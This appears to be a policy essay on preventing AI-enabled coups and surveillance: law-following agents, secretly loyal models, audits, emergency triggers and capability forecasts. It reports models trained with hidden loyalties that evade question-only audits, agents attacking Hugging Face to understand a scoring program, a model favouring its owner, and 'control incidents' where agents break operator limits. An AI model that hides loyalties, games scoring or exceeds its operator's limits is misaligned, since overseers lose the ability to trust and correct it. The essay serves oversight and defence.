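**Law-following AI.** In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that government AI agents should refuse orders that break a core set of laws, including the constitution and criminal law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A soldier has a duty to refuse an illegal order and may go to prison if he obeys it, but a court can't punish an AI agent in any way that matters to it. *Law-Following AI* (2025), which they wrote with two co-authors, illustrates the danger with a fictional president who orders a team of military cyber agents to kill her election rival.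 The agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents pass a test of whether they follow the law. This would prevent abuse rather than rely on punishing officials afterwards, which is a weak threat. They note that legal immunities often protect officials and that a president can pardon those who commit crimes for him. Models are also getting better at understanding the law. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022.

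Deciding whose reading of an unclear law the model should follow is harder. If it follows the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, that person gains enormous power. If it always defers to a committee or a court, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, a clever lawyer may talk it into using a loophole. Forethought has no complete answer and recommends testing models on as many difficult cases as possible, including absurd ones. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also expect an argument that Congress would be intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think this argument can be defeated, but are not certain the current Supreme Court would agree.

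Forethought suggests two ways to divide control of autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so a general would still have to persuade many people. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only after several senior officials approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it.

The officials need to be independent of the leader as well as numerous. If each of three officials has a 30% chance of approving an illegal order, and they decide separately, all three will approve it less than 3% of the time. If the president has appointed three loyalists who each have a 90% chance of approving it, all three will do so about 73% of the time. Congress could require the consent of someone the president can't dismiss, but the president would probably argue that this interfered with his command of the armed forces.

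**Logs and audits.** A log is useful only if someone outside the chain of command reads it. Forethought proposes that reviewers compare what each person asked a model to do with that person's official duties, because the purpose of a harmless-looking request may be clear only when it is read alongside 20 others. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list tamper-proof logs, checks on training data, audits of the finished model and monitoring during use among the defences against secret changes to a model. They consider all four seriously underdeveloped.

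Current audits could miss a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who can only question the model fail to detect them. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, direct questioning failed even when auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. Auditors therefore need access to the model's internals and training records. They should also use tools from a different supplier, because a compromised model could help hide its own faults. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show whether anyone has changed the model since the audit, but not whether the model was sound when audited.

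**Congress and the courts.** Access to a secret programme is of little use to overseers who can't understand it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the vice president after a briefing on the NSA's secret warrantless surveillance. He complained that he could not properly evaluate the programme because secrecy rules stopped him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. Members from both parties who oversee a secret AI programme should have their own cleared technical staff. A court would need similar help and a judge available at any hour.

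More overseers also mean more people who could leak. At the leak rate assumed earlier for research compartments, adding 15 overseers to a group of ten raises the yearly risk of a leak from 1% to about 2.5%. That increase seems acceptable if it allows a coup to be discovered, and most overseers need to see how officials are using a model rather than how to build it.

**Whistleblowers.** In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks on the Justice Department's advice, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. A stronger law would let employees with clearances take a complaint directly to members of Congress from both parties, and would let a court reverse any retaliation. Such a law would become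 less useful as AI replaces the employees who might complain. Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, though false alarms would be a problem.

Buying from several companies limits what one secretly loyal AI model can do. But this protection fails if several drone makers use the same lab's AI to design their products, so the Pentagon would have to ask suppliers which models they use.

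A president determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards first. Forethought accepts this, but answers that removing them would alert other people and that many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. It also relies on contract terms, which a government can't change by itself. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic weakens that argument, since officials who disliked one company's terms could buy from others, though an act of Congress would be harder to avoid.

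### An order to surround the legislature

Suppose autonomous drones help guard a country's capital, and the president learns that the legislature will vote that evening to remove him. He announces that foreign agents have infiltrated the legislature's building and orders the drones to surround it and let nobody in.

Without safeguards, an AI adviser passes the order straight to the drones. The armed forces set up this channel so that the president could still command them if he couldn't reach the defence secretary. The drones' developer trained them to follow both the law and the president. The drones can't check his claim about foreign agents, so they treat the order as legal and close off the building within minutes. Generals who object have no soldiers nearby and no way to recall the drones. A court may rule against the president the next morning, but he now controls the force that would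 have to enforce the ruling.

With safeguards in place, the drones do not carry out the order, because their rules forbid the use of autonomous weapons against citizens at home. The logging system notifies a judge and the leaders of both parties. The president then claims an exception for foreign invaders, which requires the consent of the defence secretary, the senior commander and the judge. The defence secretary agrees, but the commander asks for evidence and refuses when he gets none. The president replaces him, which takes two hours and becomes public almost immediately, but the judge still refuses to consent.

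The president now orders technicians to remove the restriction. Two people from separate teams have to approve any change to the weights, and one of them calls a member of the legislature. Half the drones use another company's model, which has to be changed separately. By then the legislators have read the notice, gathered in the building and voted.

He might still succeed if he had spent the previous year replacing the commander, the judge and the technicians with loyalists, or if he had enough human police on his side. The safeguards mainly delay him and force him to involve more people. The South Korean members needed less than three hours, so even a short delay can matter.

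The delay could also be harmful if foreign agents really had entered the building. Forethought's tentative rule would leave human soldiers responsible for suppressing an armed rebellion by citizens. Those soldiers could also act against the agents at once, and could still refuse if they found only elected members inside.

### Companies, weak states and today's models

Companies can abuse AI as well. In another of Forethought's scenarios, AI has made a chief executive's company enormously rich, and when he faces an attempt to break it up, he has his robots build an army of small drones. A government too weak to inspect the labs might not notice until it was too late. Limiting the government's power over AI would be a poor safeguard if it left executives unsupervised. But limits on the domestic use of force are more urgent for governments, because a president already commands an army and a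 chief executive would have to build one. The main safeguard needed for companies is inspectors who can see what their internal models are doing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe. It also argues that concentrated access isn't enough to show that disaster will follow, and that anyone who predicts disaster should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that strikes and mutinies lose their effect when machines do the work. This explanation becomes convincing only when AI can replace a large share of the people a ruler depends on.

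Some people worry more that states will become too weak. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that AI systems can shape what citizens believe before public institutions notice a new story spreading. A government that needs many approvals to act might also respond too slowly to an enemy attack or a runaway AI agent. Officials could reduce this problem by making it easier to stop a system than to use it. One duty officer could have the power to shut down a dangerous agent, while any use of force at home would need several approvals. Officials would still need to record each shutdown and review it quickly, because a plotter could switch off the systems that protect the legislature.

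The most common objection is that coup scenarios assume AI far more capable than any that exists. Forethought agrees that all three risk factors depend on such AI, and no army has robots that can fully replace its soldiers. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models available when they wrote lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme secretly on someone's behalf, though they thought this could change soon. OpenAI's agents have since coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, but they did so to understand a scoring program, which is much easier than hiding an allegiance for years.

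In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. xAI said it had not intended this. This one early example is weak evidence for a coup, but it shows that a model can favour its owner in ways its users don't expect. The objection is a good reason to doubt any forecast of an imminent AI-enabled coup, but a weaker reason to postpone the rules, because a leader who already has loyal AI systems is unlikely to sign a law that limits them.

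### Domestic surveillance

Governments could abuse AI for surveillance much sooner, because this requires no robots and no superhuman strategist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that features supporting authoritarian rule also appear in democracies. These features include large merged stores of personal data, too much reliance on automated decisions, and gaps in oversight. They don't depend on advanced or even very accurate AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that democratic governments have significantly increased spending on AI surveillance.

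Watching a whole population used to require an enormous staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and a large network of informers for some 16 million people. Suppose a model could read everything a typical person writes and receives in a day, about 10,000 tokens, for $1 per million tokens. Reading the messages of 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 million a day, or about $1.2 billion a year, which is a little over 1% of what the United States spends on intelligence. Collecting the messages would cost more and would generally be illegal, but the need for a large staff to read them would no longer limit surveillance.

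Analysts who object can also restrain surveillance. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify the legality of part of the NSA programme that Rockefeller had complained about. President Bush renewed it without their certification, but agreed to changes after several of them prepared to resign. An AI system that wrote the legal opinions and read the messages would not have threatened to resign. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give another example, in which AI agents at the tax authority choose political opponents for audits and leave no record of a deliberate decision that a court could examine.

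The safeguards against coups can also work here, and most are possible with current technology. Congress could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to build a file on an American, even from data it has bought. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends that emergency AI systems expire automatically, that independent boards be able to withdraw permission for them, and that governments report publicly on how they use AI. A president could evade automatic expiry by renewing the emergency, so extending the emergency should require a vote in Congress.

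Inspectors can check a random sample of searches instead of reading every one. If 1% of an agency's searches were improper, an inspector who examined 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But random checks would probably miss a single search for a senator's private messages. The system should therefore alert the court whenever someone searches for a legislator, judge, journalist or candidate, and the official who made the search should have to explain it.

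## Which measures to take at which stage

A law against AI-enabled coups is easier to pass before a leader has AI systems that would help him stage one, and a secure data centre has to be ready before someone tries to steal from it. Other measures, such as the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, need almost no preparation. A government that can't predict how fast AI will improve therefore has to decide which measures to begin now and which can wait.

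### How far AI could move before the defences are ready

The draft SL5 Standard aims to let labs reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. One way to estimate how far AI could advance before then is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. METR originally found, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but said progress might have sped up since 2024.

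If the horizon doubled every four months, it would double six times in the 24 months to the end of 2028. That would multiply it by 64, from 16 hours to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. By the end of 2029 it would reach 8,192 hours, about four years of work.

Sixteen hours is a convenient starting point, not a measurement of today's best model. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

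Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on the forecast. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the time horizons estimated for the best models may be about 30% too high, though the error could be anywhere from zero to 60%. If horizons double every four months, correcting a 30% error delays the forecast dates by only two months.

Agents' performance on real work may be much further behind their performance on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a horizon of roughly three hours. The table shows the horizon at the end of 2028 under each combination.

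| Horizon today | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range | 1,024 hours | About 172 hours |
| 3 hours, from OpenAI's research tasks | 192 hours | About 32 hours |

The lowest figure is less than a week's work, and even the highest assumes that steady growth continues. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it won't, because at an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. But OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March, so at these lower success rates the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Naam's criticism is therefore stronger about the agents' reliability than about their rate of improvement.

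Progress may also slow for technical reasons. *METR time horizons* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a large share of computing budgets. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks without such checks. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

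Evidence also suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 and its rough estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but wasn't confident about this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of METR's findings.

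Even specialists have trouble keeping up with AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made on 14 January for all of 2026 already felt much too conservative by February.

### What to start, what to prepare and what to hold back

The government has to start measures that take years to put in place before anyone knows whether they will be needed. It can wait for better evidence before taking measures that need only days, especially if they would be hard to undo.

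| When | Measure | Lead time | Cost | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Fix basic security lapses at labs | Weeks to months | Low | Easily |
| Now | One office for incident reports, and named contacts in China | Months | Low | Easily |
| Now | Clearances for a few staff at each lab | About eight months | Low | Easily |
| Now | Recruit government testers | A year or more | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Easily |
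| Now | Spare transformers for data centres | More than a year | Low beside the site's value | Yes, by resale |
| Now | Laws on surveillance and the domestic use of armed AI | Often a year or more | Low | Congress can amend them |
| Now | Secure chip research and an SL5 pilot site | Two to three years or more | Modest beside full facilities | Yes, but the money is gone |
| Hold ready | Full SL5 facilities for a few internal models | Years to build, then up to six months to put into effect | Tens of billions of dollars | Partly; the buildings have other uses |
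| Hold ready | Plans for air defence and a reaction force | Months | Low until troops deploy | Easily |
| After a trigger | Delay a release or stop a training run | Days, if the law allows it | Possibly billions in lost sales | Yes, but not the lost time |
| After a trigger | Merge the labs into a centralised project | Probably a year or more | Very high | With great difficulty |

Repairing damage quickly is useful under almost any forecast. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI accidents may become a normal part of life, as accidents are in other complex systems. A country that adopts AI later but recovers well from accidents could gain more overall than one that adopted it earlier. Backup systems in hospitals and power grids would help whether the attacker was a Chinese spy, a criminal or a runaway AI agent.

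Even a measure held ready takes time to put into effect. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8 times during the six months a lab might need to implement SL5. If officials want the protection in place before a model can do 1,000-hour tasks, they have to order it when the horizon is about 350 hours.

### Triggers and who declares them

A trigger is an event or test result that officials agree in advance will lead to a specific action. Without one, they are likely to argue about the evidence and the response at the same time, probably during a crisis.

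**Cyber capability** is the easiest to test. The government could require SL4 protection once a model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a major operating system without human help, and SL5 once it can do this reliably against well-defended networks. The NSA already runs classified tests for Executive Order 14409. The hazard scale in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* could link such test results to safeguards.

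**Automated AI research** is much harder to measure. Suppose the trigger is progress at twice the earlier rate. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic may have passed that point or be well short of it. A first trigger of this kind should therefore bring inspectors and more frequent reports rather than a halt. A halt should require several signs together, such as faster progress for two quarters in a row and agents that complete most long research tasks without help. OpenAI wants labs to be required to publish such indicators.

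Credible evidence that a model has been stolen should be enough for steps that are easy to undo, such as cutting the lab's outside connections and changing its keys. Most state intruders go undetected, so waiting for confirmation could take years. A confirmed theft would justify stopping work on the next model until the lab has repaired the weakness that allowed it. It should also start an urgent effort to secure whatever systems the stolen model can attack.

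On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" as a significant, uninstructed action by an AI agent that breaks its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a planted backdoor count as instructed, so sabotage by a foreign spy would need its own trigger. The agencies also defined near-misses, which could serve as an early warning.

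It is often unclear who is responsible for declaring that a threshold has been crossed. After the Anthropic study, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that the company seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But when METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said its work was not meant to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. If a company loses money by declaring that a threshold has been crossed, it shouldn't be the only one able to declare it.

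CAISI, now called CAISSI, would be a natural choice to decide whether a model has met the technical test, with the NSA covering classified tests. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had also asked it to report informally to a White House office. Until the centre is more independent, it would be safer to let either CAISSI or the NSA declare that a model had met the test, giving written reasons to cleared members of Congress. A cabinet secretary would then decide on the response, and the company could appeal to a court within days.

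### How emergency powers would end

American national emergencies can last for decades. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end it sooner only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979.

Emergency orders on AI need a shorter limit, since at the fast pace there would be three doublings in a year. Congress could let an order run for 90 days and require a vote in both houses to extend it. If Congress did nothing, the power would end, and the president couldn't veto that. The order should also state what would end it early. For example, a delay imposed to protect power grids would end once testers confirmed that the grids had been repaired.

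Officials would also have to undo the emergency measures when the order expired. A government that had copied a model's weights into its own facility would still have them unless the law required it to delete them and let an inspector confirm the deletion. Troops would leave the site, and employees would regain access to compartments closed for the emergency. Separating merged companies would be much harder, which is a strong reason not to create a centralised project under a temporary power.

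Security rules meant to be permanent should not have an expiry date. Congress let the chemical plant security programme lapse in 2023, and a similar deadline could accidentally end a lab's basic duty to protect its weights.

### Three sets of advice for Washington

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh, describes four plans that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses to think about how far governments are willing to act. The post is not the group's formal position, although Marsh says most of its employees tentatively agree with it.

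| Plan | Political will | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China both want a deal | They slow AI development and verify that the other does too |
| B | Washington is committed but has no strong agreement | It builds a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging rivals, and spends it on safety research |
| C | Washington does little | A fairly cautious company tries to get far enough ahead to slow down later |
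| D | Washington does little | Companies race, and a handful of their employees work on the worst risks |

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest and the least likely. To make it possible, he would create a temporary joint committee of Congress on AGI that can summon lab leaders, and a registry of AI chips' locations and owners. He would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

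AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* turns Plan A into a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes it as a call for a temporary pause in frontier research and reports that supporters of rapid development have dismissed it. A reader commenting on the announcement raises a more practical objection, that a government so afraid of AI companies might simply take them over.

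The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. The institute reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR model projects that more than 99% of tasks will be automated by 2032. The institute proposes setting risk thresholds in advance. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work, protection against AI attacks, or wider use of existing models.

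In the companion article, Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI write the thresholds with advice from companies and outside testers. Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of a shift in resources, which would let officials delay. They want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget, and to have its own staff inside the labs. They would also fund technology for checking how a foreign data centre uses its chips. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work in that field.

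The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, focuses more on how government operates. Its paper *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, calls for the US government to get better at noticing new AI risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. Its nine recommendations include contingency plans for particular risks and a working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council. Officials would also draft a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing fails.

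All three want more expertise in government, a stronger CAISI and contact with China before a crisis, but for different reasons. Marsh wants to make an agreement to slow down more likely. The Institute for Progress isn't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, so it wants to keep the option open. Egan and colleagues present these measures mainly as a way to protect American leadership in AI from disasters and clumsy rules.

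They also differ on security. The institute wants agreed guidelines for protecting model weights and a prototype in a government facility. Marsh agrees that SL5 data centres would greatly reduce theft, but he isn't sure they would help overall, because poor security lets rivals see a lab's progress and secrecy could hide a sudden leap. A pilot site with inspectors would address much of this concern, but a large secret complex would not. On China, the institute wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, whereas Marsh fears that a bigger lead could make Washington less willing to make a deal.

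### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has been running exercises in which players act as the National Security Council's senior committee on the day after an AI crisis. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. According to RAND researcher Girven, the team had completed 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours. That is about 13 players a session.

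*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots. Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, ran four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). In the Viral Uplift exercises, 119 officials, analysts and specialists faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

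The clearest general lesson is that governments are unlikely to manage the risks in time by themselves, because AI moves faster than regulation and most of the expertise is in private firms. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) bases this conclusion on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research. It recommends that frontier developers and cloud companies have formal routes for passing warnings upwards, and that companies using AI in important work have procedures for people to override it.

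That conclusion helps a government decide whom to involve, but it is much less useful for predicting what officials would choose under pressure. A two-hour game can reveal that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to order a lab to stop, but not whether the lab would obey or whether tired officials would choose differently after a week of bad news. The next exercises should therefore include the lab engineers and CAISI testers who would have to act, and participants should practise lifting an emergency order as well as imposing one.

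### Acting too early and acting too late

A government that prepares too early wastes money, but if AI stalls, a pilot site can still protect other secrets and trained testers can check ordinary software. It can do more lasting damage by using its strongest powers too early, which could drive researchers abroad, alarm China or leave a president with control he won't give up. A false alarm would also make people more likely to ignore the next warning.

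A government that acts too late may be unable to correct its mistake, because the theft of a model can't be undone. Egan and colleagues call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many risks, since good safeguards take time to develop. They add that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. The Institute for Progress similarly fears that frightened politicians would choose crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

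Suppose a secure facility takes 30 months to build. It opens in mid-2029 if work starts now, or in mid-2030 if officials wait a year for better evidence. At the fast pace, AI goes through three more doublings during that year. Waiting a year before acquiring the power to stop a training run could also be harmful, but once the law exists, waiting to use that power delays the response by only the few days it takes to issue the order.

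Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to 12 months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. If he is right, a building that opens in 2029 will be far too late, and a government needs measures it can have working by spring, such as incident reports, limits on what leaves a lab's network and clear authority to stop a dangerous run. If Naam is right, there is time to build good facilities and test them properly. Nobody yet knows which of them is closer, so a government should pass the quick measures first and start the slow ones in the same budget. It should use troops, long shutdowns and mergers only after a trigger that someone outside the White House can check.
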